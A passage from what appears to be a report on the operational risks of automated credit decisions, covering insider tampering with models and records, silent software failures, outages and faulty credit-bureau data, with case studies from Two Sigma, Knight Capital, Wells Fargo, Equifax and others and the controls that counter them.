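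According to the 2020 article, manipulation was widespread, and low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

This evidence is unusually strong because it combines real lending decisions, a log that officers did not know about, a sudden change in the cut-off, and data on who repaid. Most other public cases involve a handful of people and rest on accusations. However, the study covers only one bank, and its data are more than 15 years old. It also cannot prove that any particular officer lied, since some customers may have given a more favourable figure themselves after the first refusal.

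The officers' bonuses probably mattered a good deal. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, analysed a controlled experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Origination rates rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%. These figures measure looser lending in general, and tampering may account for only part of it.

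### A researcher who changed models after approval

The best-documented example of an insider allegedly changing the parameters of live financial models comes from Two Sigma, which is a New York investment firm, not a lender. It uses models to forecast prices and decide what to buy and sell for its clients.

In January 2025 Two Sigma settled charges brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. According to the SEC's order, employees knew of weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. It had no written procedures for dealing with them and failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a breach of the rule that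 protects whistleblowers.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) names the employee as Jian Wu and says he manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had allegedly told the firm that these models made unique forecasts, when his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. As a result, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

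Federal prosecutors filed criminal charges on the same day in September 2025. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models, then secretly changed their parameters. He also allegedly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. As a result, the firm paid him about $23 million for the year. When it discovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the parameters again to hide what he had done. Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024.

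Going by these dates, the firm had known of weaknesses for at least two and a half years before the alleged tampering began. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) quotes a court filing in which Wu blamed the firm's controls, saying they were inadequate because of a feud between its founders.

Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, with a maximum sentence of 20 years on each. He was a fugitive in September 2025, and prosecutors were trying to seize his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). There seems to be no public report of an arrest or trial since, so the charges remain unproved.

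A lender would be open to the same kind of tampering if its live system read the model's weights from a file or database that developers could edit. The motive could also be similar, since a developer whose bonus depends on how many good loans a model finds might loosen the model after it has been approved, when the first defaults are still a year away.

### Tampering at xAI, ByteDance and the credit bureaus

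An insider can change a language model's behaviour without altering its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to add further checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish the prompts.

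It was at least the second such incident that year. In February, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt. Both explanations come from the company. If they are right, an employee could bypass xAI's review process in February, and somebody still could three months later. A lender that keeps its instructions for reading payslips in an editable prompt has the same weakness.

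ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says a former intern tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company shared out resources. ByteDance dismissed him that August and sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and an apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that the Haidian District Court in Beijing accepted the case, but no outcome seems to be public. ByteDance said the tampering did not affect its official projects or business. The intern had no obvious financial motive, so a lender that looks only for insiders who profit could miss someone like him.

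People have sold changes to credit records for about as long as lenders have kept those records on computers. A September 1976 newspaper report, which the American credit bureau TRW sent to the Alaska legislature in 1984, describes a scheme in TRW's offices. A federal indictment accused six men of finding people with poor credit records and charging them up to $1,500 for an improvement. A TRW file clerk deleted bankruptcies and missed payments, and sometimes added good history, apparently for $50 a record. Up to 130 people may have bought changes between August 1974 and March 1975, and many of them then got loans or credit cards and defaulted. The clerk became a government witness.

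A similar scheme began in February 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud at Credit Bureaus Alleged*, prosecutors said that a credit-repair firm had bribed credit bureau employees to remove damaging information from files, and that more than 50 businesses had lost over $6 million. An employee of Experian, the successor to TRW's credit business, received $300 to $500 a week and later pleaded guilty to fraud. She had passed rigorous screening and was one of relatively few people allowed to change files. Experian said its monitoring had detected anomalies in her work, but it did not catch her until early 2002. Neither prosecutors nor consumer advocates could recall an earlier case of the kind, although the TRW indictment had come less than 30 years before.

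### Separation of duties and least privilege

Separation of duties means that no single person can both make and approve a sensitive change. In model development, it usually takes the form of change control, in which a developer proposes a change, somebody else tests and approves it, and a third person or an automatic process deploys it. The rule works only if it covers every way of changing the live system. At Two Sigma, Wu allegedly changed parameters after approval, and xAI's review process did not stop an employee from editing the prompt directly. A lender therefore has to enforce the rule in software, so that the live system rejects any unapproved change, whoever makes it.

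The reviewer should also choose the test data. Otherwise, a developer can test the model on data that make it look better than it is, as prosecutors accuse Wu of doing.

Loan officers need a different version of this defence. At the European bank, the same person entered the figures, saw the result and earned the bonus. The bank kept salary certificates and later checked a random sample of files, but it did not check each loan before paying it out. A salary certificate proves only income, and no document in the file would show a debt that the officer left out. This may be why lower debts and costs were the changes associated with more defaults.

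The bank could have asked a second person to review every application that failed and then passed after an officer changed its inputs. This would have meant reviewing about 5,600 of 242,011 applications, or one in 43. The check would probably have worked well at first, but officers who learned of it could enter the lower debt figure on the first attempt. Berg and colleagues could trust the first entries because officers did not know anyone was recording them. A lender that announces such a check also needs to review some applications at random and get debt figures directly from a credit bureau.

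Least privilege means that people have only the access their work requires. A loan officer may need to see a bureau score but not to edit it, and a developer can build a new model without write access to the live one. Contractors' access should end when their contract does. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could tamper, but it doesn't stop those whose job is to make the changes. The clerk at TRW and the employee at Experian could alter files because their jobs required it. The lender or bureau therefore also needs to require a second approval for the most valuable changes, such as deleting a bankruptcy.

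Banks can also change what an insider stands to gain. Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either avoid skewed incentives or have robust ways to detect false entries. A bank could hold back part of each bonus until the loan has run for a year. But officers might then refuse reasonable applicants to protect their bonuses, and the scheme would not deter anyone who takes bribes or bears a grudge.

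### Tamper-evident logs and a signed model registry

A log of who changed what is useful only if the person who made the change cannot edit it. One way to make edits visible is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
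h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose entry 2 records that a developer changed the constant from −4.0 to −4.3. If the developer later edits the entry, h₂ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But a developer who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes and produce a new, consistent chain. If the lender sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, the developer can go undetected only when rewriting entries made since the last hash was sent.

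A tamper-evident log can still go unread. The European bank had a complete record of its officers' attempts but made little use of it until researchers analysed the data. A useful log triggers alerts, for example when an officer makes five attempts for one customer in 15 minutes, and someone outside the sales department has to follow them up.

A model registry is a store of approved models, each with the lender's digital signature. The signature has to cover the code that prepares the inputs as well as the weights and settings. If the constant is in a separate settings table, a developer can change it to −4.3 without invalidating the signature on the model file. The person who signs the model should not be the one who built it. Even then, a reviewer can sign a model without noticing a hidden rule in it or knowing that somebody relabelled the training data.

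### Re-scoring stored applications with the approved model

A lender can test whether the live system is using the approved model by running stored applications through a clean copy of that model on a separate computer. Given the same inputs, the copy should give the same results as the live system, apart from tiny rounding differences.

If a developer has changed the constant to −4.3, the live system gives the refused applicant a probability of 8.3% and approves her, while the approved model gives 10.9%. The difference in log-odds is 0.3 for her and for every other applicant, which points to the constant. A change to the weight on the debt-to-income ratio would produce differences that grow with the ratio. If someone has raised the cut-off instead, the probabilities will match, but the system will have approved applicants with probabilities above 10%.

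The comparison should cover every application. If five of 100,000 applications trigger a hidden rule in the code, a random sample of 1% has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Scoring all 100,000 again takes little computing time with a simple model. It takes more with a language model, whose answers may also vary slightly between runs.

If the SEC's account is correct, this check would probably have exposed the changes at Two Sigma, because the approved versions would have made different forecasts from the same market data. It would not have caught the European bank's loan officers. When an officer enters a ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.45, the live system and the approved model both calculate 9.8% and approve the loan. Finding the false figure requires comparing it with something outside the application, such as a bureau record, or with the officer's earlier attempts. The check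 would also miss a rule that was already in the model when the lender approved it.

Rerunning stored applications through the approved model can reveal tampering with the live one, but only if the stored inputs are accurate. An insider who can edit applications after the decision could change the ratio in the file until the approved model gives the same result as the live one. The lender should therefore record the inputs at the moment of scoring, where neither loan officers nor developers can edit them. It should also keep every approved version of the model with its dates of use, so that legitimate updates aren't mistaken for tampering. It should list overrides separately, because in those cases the final decision is supposed to differ from the model's.

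Hall suggests a related check in his list for O'Reilly, which is to run the model on the lender's own employees, consultants and contractors and look for surprisingly good results. This takes little effort and might expose training data that someone has altered in their own favour. It would miss an insider who sells approvals to strangers, or a hidden rule that an employee's ordinary details do not trigger.

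### Collusion and administrators

Two people who work together can defeat separation of duties, since one can make the change and the other approve it. A lender can make this harder by assigning reviewers at random. If one of 20 reviewers is corrupt, a dishonest developer has a 5% chance of getting that reviewer. But if the developer can withdraw a request and submit it again, the chance of getting that reviewer at least once rises above 50% after 14 attempts. The system should send a resubmitted request back to the same reviewer and report people who withdraw requests unusually often. Random assignment is little help when a manager pressures all the reviewers.

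Moving staff between jobs can help, because a successor may notice what a colleague agreed to ignore. Berg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a rotation policy affected what loan officers reported about borrowers. But when an officer moves, the bank loses some of that officer's knowledge of the customer.

System administrators are harder to guard against because they maintain the logs, the access rights and often the computer that holds the signing key. An administrator could switch off logging, change the constant, and restore both before anyone looks. If log entries were sent immediately to a system run by a different department, switching off logging would leave a gap in that system's record, though the record might not show what happened during it. The lender can also split the signing key so that two administrators have to act together, and have the internal auditors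 do the re-scoring on their own computer.

Somebody still has to administer the second system, so these measures cannot rule out tampering, but they would require more people to take part and alter more records. A small lender with two or three technical staff may not have enough people for this, and would then need an outside auditor to hold the log and the approved copy of the model.

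## What happens when part of the lender's own IT fails?

A lender's system can also fail without anyone interfering with it. If nobody notices the failure, it can continue for years, whereas an outage may last for hours.

### An outage and a silent failure

Suppose a lender's software gets each applicant's income from a separate program. If that program crashes, the lender's software cannot calculate a debt-to-income ratio, the application form shows an error, and engineers start looking for the cause.

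Now suppose the service keeps running, but an update makes it send annual income where the scorecard expects monthly income. The refused applicant's income appears twelve times too large, so her ratio falls from 0.45 to 0.0375. Then z = −4.0 + 0.15 + 0.1 = −3.75, and her probability of default drops from 10.9% to 2.3%. No error message appears, and the lender approves her.

The mistake affects everyone else too. Even a person whose debt payments take up their whole income would appear to have a debt-to-income ratio of 0.083, which adds only 0.33 to the log-odds. The lender would approve that person if their bureau score were 504 or more. Re-scoring the applications with a clean copy of the model would not help, because the copy would receive the same wrong incomes.

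The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because people complain when they are refused a loan but rarely when they are wrongly given one. If the scorecard is built for annual income but receives monthly income, the applicant's ratio becomes 5.4 and her probability of default almost 100%. The lender then refuses nearly everybody and gets complaints the same day.

The same fault can make some software stop working and other software keep running with wrong results. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, scores visitors to tell people from automated programs. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate rows into the file of inputs for this scoring system. The file listed more than 200 inputs instead of the usual 60 or so, according to ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services. Cloudflare's newer software returned error pages.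 Its older software kept working but gave visitors a score of zero, as ilert's *Postmortem Library* explains, so websites that blocked low scores turned real people away. A lender's software could similarly record a missing probability of default as 0%, which would approve everyone.

### Common causes of silent failures

*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of engineering shortcuts in AI systems and sorts the resulting weaknesses into 31 types. Many stay hidden for a long time and spread from one part of a system to others. In lending, four causes are especially likely.

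Units and formats can change, as in the income example. Dates are another common case. The date 03/04 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Both are valid dates, so the software accepts either one and may miscalculate how long someone has been in their job.

Data can also go stale. If the nightly job that copies loan balances stops on Monday, a loan taken out on Tuesday will still be missing from the customer's record on Friday. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the markets opened on Monday. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

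Parts of the lender's system may run software versions that don't match. Suppose a new application form uses code 3 for "unemployed", but the model was trained on data from an older form where code 3 meant "self-employed". The model will then score unemployed applicants as self-employed. At Bank A, the planning case from the Institute for Future Initiatives, the training data and live data have the same layout. Their columns are therefore in the same order, but a column labelled "income" can still hold monthly figures in one table and annual figures in the other.

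Finally, a new version of the model may reach only some of the lender's servers, which engineers call a partial deployment. If one server in eight still runs the old model, about one applicant in eight gets the old model's decision. The lender may refuse an applicant, then approve them when they reapply a minute later. Engineers may struggle to reproduce the problem, since most of their tests will reach a server with the right version.

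### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 a partial deployment nearly destroyed Knight. The firm's order router split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later its engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

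In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme began on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. That server had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

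Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, and it paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

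Knight at least found out the same morning, whereas a lender with one outdated server might not notice until loans began to default.

### Loan decisions that went wrong for years

Two banks have made wrong lending decisions for years because of faults in their own software. Both used fixed formulas, but a trained model would err in the same way if given the same false inputs.

When American homeowners fall behind on a mortgage, their bank may offer a loan modification, which eases the terms to help them keep the house. From at least 2011 until April 2018, the formulas Wells Fargo used to decide who qualified overstated legal fees, so the bank failed to offer modifications to some eligible borrowers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes the case in *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022). Wells Fargo noticed the problem in late 2013, concluded that it did not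 harm borrowers, and tried to correct the fees anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked.

Wells Fargo's estimate of the damage grew as it investigated. In November 2018 it reported that it had wrongly refused loan modifications to 870 customers and foreclosed on about 545 of them, up from an earlier estimate of 400 foreclosures, according to Fortune (2018). By 2022 the bank was compensating about 3,200 accounts, an average of roughly $24,000 each, for all the wrong outcomes it had found by then, including wrongful foreclosures. In a separate error that lasted five years, it recorded about 190 living borrowers as dead and did not consider them for a modification.

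At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the error favoured applicants. Between July 2011 and September 2015, the program that checked whether some customers could afford an overdraft counted their declared housing costs as $0. It also replaced their declared living costs with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower. In the toy scorecard, if two thirds of the refused applicant's debt payments were for a mortgage, leaving out the mortgage payments would cut her ratio to 0.15 and her probability of default to 3.6%.

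Commonwealth Bank approved 9,577 overdrafts that it should have declined and set 1,152 limits too high, according to *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties* (2016), a notice from ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. Some of these customers had declared expenses greater than their income, so the bank could have found the error by comparing its calculation with their application forms. But Commonwealth Bank (2016) said the error affected fewer than 2% of its overdraft customers, too few to change its overall figures much.

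### The outages of 2025 and 2026

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, disrupted many companies, including the payment app Venmo (SiliconANGLE, *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline*, 2025). A series of outages affected large American organisations in November 2026. The table combines AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* with the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

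| Organisation | Duration | Stated cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | Two automatic processes interfered with each other and erased a database's network address | Errors and failed logins for many companies |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Hours | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | Email, Teams and Copilot interrupted |
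| Federal Aviation Administration, November 2026 | More than 4 hours | A network malfunction | Flights grounded nationwide |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 2026 | Hours | A software bug that affected internal hardware | Delayed payments |
| Apple, November 2026 | Not reported | An internal update | App Store and Apple Music interrupted |
| National Security Agency, November 2026 | Not reported | Security patches, according to the director of national intelligence | A classified network offline |

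The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the November outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Several began with a change meant to improve the system. Lenders need to install security patches quickly, but a hurried patch can itself cause an outage.

JPMorgan Chase's outage on 16 November also affected customers of other banks. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that payments to and from Chase through the Zelle transfer network were slow even though the network itself was working. Chase said customers still had access to their accounts and money, but *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) reports that customers had trouble accessing both. Neither source mentions loan decisions, but a lender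 that approved a loan that day might have been unable to pay it into a Chase account on time.

AWS gives the most detailed explanation. It ran three copies of a program that updates the addresses of its DynamoDB database, so that the others could continue if one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, leaving no addresses. Engineers had to repair this themselves because the automatic system could not.

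The database recovered within three hours, but AWS could not reliably start new virtual servers for about 14 hours, partly because a backlog of work overwhelmed the system that manages them, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected. A lender that planned to start backup servers in the same region could not have relied on that plan, while one with a backup already running might have had only the database failure to deal with.

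### How often will a chain of components fail?

Availability can be measured as the share of time that a service works. If a loan decision needs several components at once, and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

A lender's system might need ten components to work at once, including a website, a login service, a database and a model server. If each works 99.9% of the time, each one is down for less than nine hours a year. But all ten work at once only about 99.0% of the time (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990), so the whole system is down for about 87 hours a year.

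A lender can reduce this by building two separate paths to a decision, because the service then stops only when both are down:

A = 1 − (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂)

If two independent paths each work 99% of the time, at least one of them works 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 99.99% of the time, which leaves about 53 minutes a year when both are down.

The calculation is wrong if the paths share a component. Suppose both depend on a login service that works 99.9% of the time. The combined availability is then 0.9999 × 0.999 = 99.89%, and downtime rises to nearly ten hours a year. Two paths that run on the same cloud provider have a similar weakness. Using two of the provider's regions may not be enough, since during the AWS outage some customers could not log in to the management website even in regions that were otherwise working.

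The switch between paths also has to work. If it fails one time in ten, the lender is back to more than nine hours of downtime a year, so testing the switch regularly is worthwhile.

None of these figures include silent failures. An income service that sends annual figures without interruption has an availability of 100%.

### Fallbacks during an outage

A lender needs to decide in advance what to do with applications when a component is down. It is better to tell applicants that it cannot decide yet than to refuse them all. Refusing everyone protects the lender's money, but a lender that normally approves 60% of 10,000 daily applicants would wrongly refuse 6,000 people in a day. Those refusals might also enter its records as genuine decisions.

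Queuing applications works well for mortgages, which take weeks anyway, but not for someone who needs credit at a shop's till. The lender also has to fetch fresh data before it decides, because an applicant may have borrowed elsewhere while waiting.

During an outage, a lender can keep approving small loans to existing customers, such as up to $500 for those who have never missed a payment. If 1,000 people accept and 8% default instead of the usual 5%, the extra loss is at most $15,000. The lender should also cap the total it lends this way during each outage. Otherwise, a criminal group that knows the rule could flood one of the lender's services with traffic to cause an outage, then apply for hundreds of small loans.

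Another option is a simpler model that does not need the missing data. If the income service is down, the toy scorecard has no debt-to-income ratio. The lender could assume a cautious ratio of 0.50 for everyone, approve applicants with a bureau score of 670 or more, and hold the rest for later. This would be too generous to people with heavier debts, since an applicant with a score of 670 and a true ratio of 0.80 has a 27% chance of default. The lender should therefore keep loans approved this way small. This model cannot be used if the bureau score is also missing.

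Few lenders have enough staff to decide every application by hand during an outage. An officer who spends 12 minutes on each application can decide 40 in an eight-hour day, so a lender that receives 10,000 applications a day would need 250 officers. Suppose it has 25, who normally examine the 10% of cases that the model refers to them. In a one-day outage they can decide 1,000 applications, and 9,000 have to wait. The next day the system scores 19,000 applications and refers 1,900 to the officers, who can again handle only 1,000. Even if they work a fifth longer every day, they need most of a week to catch up.

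Manual work is best for urgent or unusual cases, while the rest can wait in a queue or go to a simpler model. Officers must still be able to open the applications, which they cannot do if the files are in the database that has failed.

Bank A's plan has the IT and loan departments agree on a manual procedure in advance, but it includes no estimate of how many officers the procedure would need.

A fallback must start when a component returns wrong responses as well as when it returns none. AWS had designed its customer support website to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the 2025 outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, so the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

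The response to an alert should be no broader than the problem. Until October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it believed, largely because of an automated detector, that a deposit was fraudulent. According to the CFPB, the freezes lasted at least two weeks on average, and the bank is paying over $160 million to more than a million customers. It has since begun to hold only the suspicious deposit where that is enough to prevent further fraud.

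### Data checks, staged releases and circuit breakers

The simplest data check rejects impossible values, such as a negative income. It would not catch the income error, because a ratio of 0.0375 is possible, so the lender also needs to look at many applicants together. If the median ratio was 0.30 last week and is 0.025 this morning, the units are probably wrong. But if only one payroll company has switched to annual figures and it supplies 2% of the incomes, the median will hardly move. The lender should therefore check each source separately and compare the income it receives with the income stated on the application form.

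A lender can also send each server a test application with a known answer every few minutes. The refused applicant's details should always produce 10.9%, so a server that gives a different figure probably has the wrong version. The test can detect a change in the units of income only if it gets the income from the live income service instead of supplying the figure itself.

In a staged release, the lender tries the new version on a small share of applications before replacing the old one. With 100 applications and a normal approval rate of 60%, chance alone typically moves the rate by about five percentage points. The lender would notice a jump to 90% but couldn't distinguish a rise to 63% from chance, so later stages need thousands of applications.

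Staged installation catches faults only if the new code is in use during the stages. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that activated the faulty server did not arrive until 1 August. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Even a long trial can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, as Microsoft's defect did for months after the company began installing its fix. Lenders should also rehearse returning to the old version, because Knight's attempt to do so spread the problem.

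A circuit breaker is software that stops automatic decisions when a measure passes a preset limit. Suppose the income error raises the approval rate from 60% to 90%. Without a breaker, a lender with 10,000 applications a day would make 3,000 extra loans before the next morning. A breaker that stops approvals when the rate over the last 200 applications reaches 75% would probably act after about 100 decisions made with the error, or 15 minutes. The lender would have made around 30 extra loans by then. Normal variation in the approval rate would rarely trigger the breaker.

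The same breaker would not have helped at the Commonwealth Bank, where the error affected too few customers to change the total much. A breaker can also stop a healthy system. During the AWS outage, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service, and engineers had to disable the automatic removal. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity can be removed this way. In lending, a breaker could pause automatic approvals and queue applications while the website keeps accepting them.

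### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires EU banks and many other financial firms to prepare for technology failures. Most must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also require some firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally every three years.

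The firms must keep continuity plans and test them yearly, including the switch from main systems to backups. If they restore backup data using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the originals. These rules should help with an outage, but a yearly test is less likely to reveal a silent failure. For example, a service that supplies income data could pass its test in March and start sending figures in the wrong units in April.

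DORA also covers technology suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with them, consider whether it relies too heavily on one company, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. The bank remains responsible for meeting its obligations even if a supplier causes the failure. European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they published a first list of 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

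The act does not require a bank to use two cloud providers, so a bank can comply and still be unable to lend when its only provider goes down. It also leaves out many lenders that are not banks. It covers crowdfunding platforms and payment companies, for example, but not consumer lenders in general.

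## What happens when an outside database is wrong, altered or unreachable?

Some of the most important inputs to a loan decision come from databases the lender does not own. The lender cannot test or repair these databases, and it may not learn that one has gone wrong until the owner admits it.

### What lenders look up

| Outside record | What the lender learns from it | What the lender can check without it |
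|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Past loans, missed payments and a score | The applicant's earlier loans from this lender |
| Identity register | Whether a name, birth date and identity number belong together | The applicant's documents |
| Death register | Whether someone is using a dead person's identity | Whether the applicant can appear in person with identification |
| Income service or bank-account feed | Earnings, rent and regular debt payments | Payslips and paper statements |

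A lender can read every row of its own database, see who changed it and rerun the software that uses it. A credit bureau sends the lender only its answer to a query about one person. The lender does not see the program that calculated the answer, and the bureau may replace that program without telling anyone.

Bureaus in turn rely on records from other organisations. Equifax, one of the three main American bureaus, collects data from lenders and other companies, known as furnishers, and gets bankruptcy records from a vendor. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, found that Equifax did not meaningfully audit, monitor or test that vendor's data. A bankruptcy record can therefore pass from a court through the vendor and the bureau to a lender without anyone checking it against the original.

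### Zero, average or missing?

Suppose an applicant to the toy scorecard has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and a true bureau score of 640. Her probability of default is 9.1%, so the lender approves her. If the bureau reports a score 25 points too low, the lender refuses her. If the bureau does not respond, the software may substitute its own number for the missing score.

| Score the software uses | Probability of default | Decision |
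|---|---|---|
| 640 (true) | 9.1% | Approve |
| 615 (25 points too low) | 11.4% | Refuse |
| 0 (empty field read as zero) | 98% | Refuse |
| 700 (the average applicant) | 5.2% | Approve |

If a failed lookup returns a score of zero, the lender refuses the applicant, since even a person with no debts then gets a 92% probability of default. If the whole feed fails, staff will notice quickly. But if one lookup in a hundred fails, a lender that normally approves 60% of applicants will approve 59.4%, and the wrong refusals will look like any others.

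Filling in the average score looks more reasonable but is just as dangerous. With 700 filled in, the lender approves anyone with a ratio below about 0.576, however bad their record. Someone with a ratio of 0.40 and a true score of 550 has a 19.8% chance of default and still gets the loan. Dishonest applicants can also misspell their name or give a wrong birth date so that the bureau finds no file and the lender treats a terrible record as an average one.

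Software can also misread a bureau's special codes as scores. If a bureau sends 999 to mean "no file found" and the software treats it as a score, the applicant's estimated probability of default falls to 0.3%.

An explicit missing value is a marker that the software cannot use in arithmetic. It stops the calculation, so the lender has to query the bureau again, query another bureau or use one of the fallbacks it prepared for its own outages. The marker should also record why the score is missing, such as "no file found" or "no answer", because only the first gives the lender information about the applicant.

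A lender can add "no file found" to the scorecard as an input, m, which is 1 for people without a file and 0 for everyone else:

z = −4.0 + 4 × (debt-to-income ratio) − 0.01 × (1 − m) × (bureau score − 650) + b × m

The lender estimates b from earlier borrowers who had no file. If b is 0.6, an applicant with a ratio of 0.40 and no file has a 14.2% probability of default. Filling in a score of 590 would give the same result, so b is equivalent to a filled-in score, but it is based on how borrowers without files repaid. The lender should not use b during an outage, because that would treat people with long credit histories as if they had none. XGBoost has a similar weakness, because it sends missing values down a branch chosen in training. If everyone in the training data had a score, that choice is not based on any evidence.

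### The Equifax coding error of 2022

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The new code used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate inputs such as the number of credit enquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into live service.

If the date had stuck at 1 January, someone who applied for three credit cards in March would appear to have made no recent enquiries, and their score would be too high. The score would be too low for someone who applied for three in December and none since, because they would still appear to be looking for credit.

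Equifax began investigating on 22 March, fixed part of the problem on 6 April and fixed the rest on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). That August, Equifax (2022) said publicly that most scores had not changed. Later figures come from the CFPB's order and the AJC's report on the class action, *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

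| Effect on people's scores | Number of people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score misreported | About 4 million | AJC |
| Score at least 10 points too low | More than 600,000 | CFPB |
| Score at least 25 points too low | 139,000 | CFPB |
| Score changed by at least 25 points | Fewer than 300,000 | Equifax |

Equifax's figure seems to include both increases and decreases in scores. If so, up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high, and some may have received loans that lenders would otherwise have refused.

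Nobody seems to have published a count of the people whom lenders refused or charged more. The CFPB said only that thousands may have been offered worse terms, while Equifax said after an initial analysis that a small number may have received a different decision. The first lawsuit, Jenkins' *Class Action Complaint* (2022), describes one such case. Nydia Jenkins of Florida had preapproval for a car loan in January 2022, at an estimated $350 a month. In early April a Toyota dealer refused her, and she says the refusal letter showed a score wrong by 130 points. She borrowed elsewhere and paid $252 every two weeks, or about $546 a month. These are allegations, and the two loans may have differed in other ways.

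The complaint also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that 18% of applicants at one big bank had scores that were wrong by an average of 8 points. At a large car lender, a few applicants went from having no score to one in the 700s, or the reverse. A marker for missing scores would not have helped these applicants, because the bureau had sent the wrong result.

Equifax said the error did not change any information in credit reports. An applicant who checked her report would therefore have found nothing to correct. A lender that calculated its own score from Equifax's inputs could also have been affected, because Equifax had sold some of those inputs with the same error. The CFPB also found a separate mistake from March 2022 that did change credit files, duplicating disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 of them. Equifax did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

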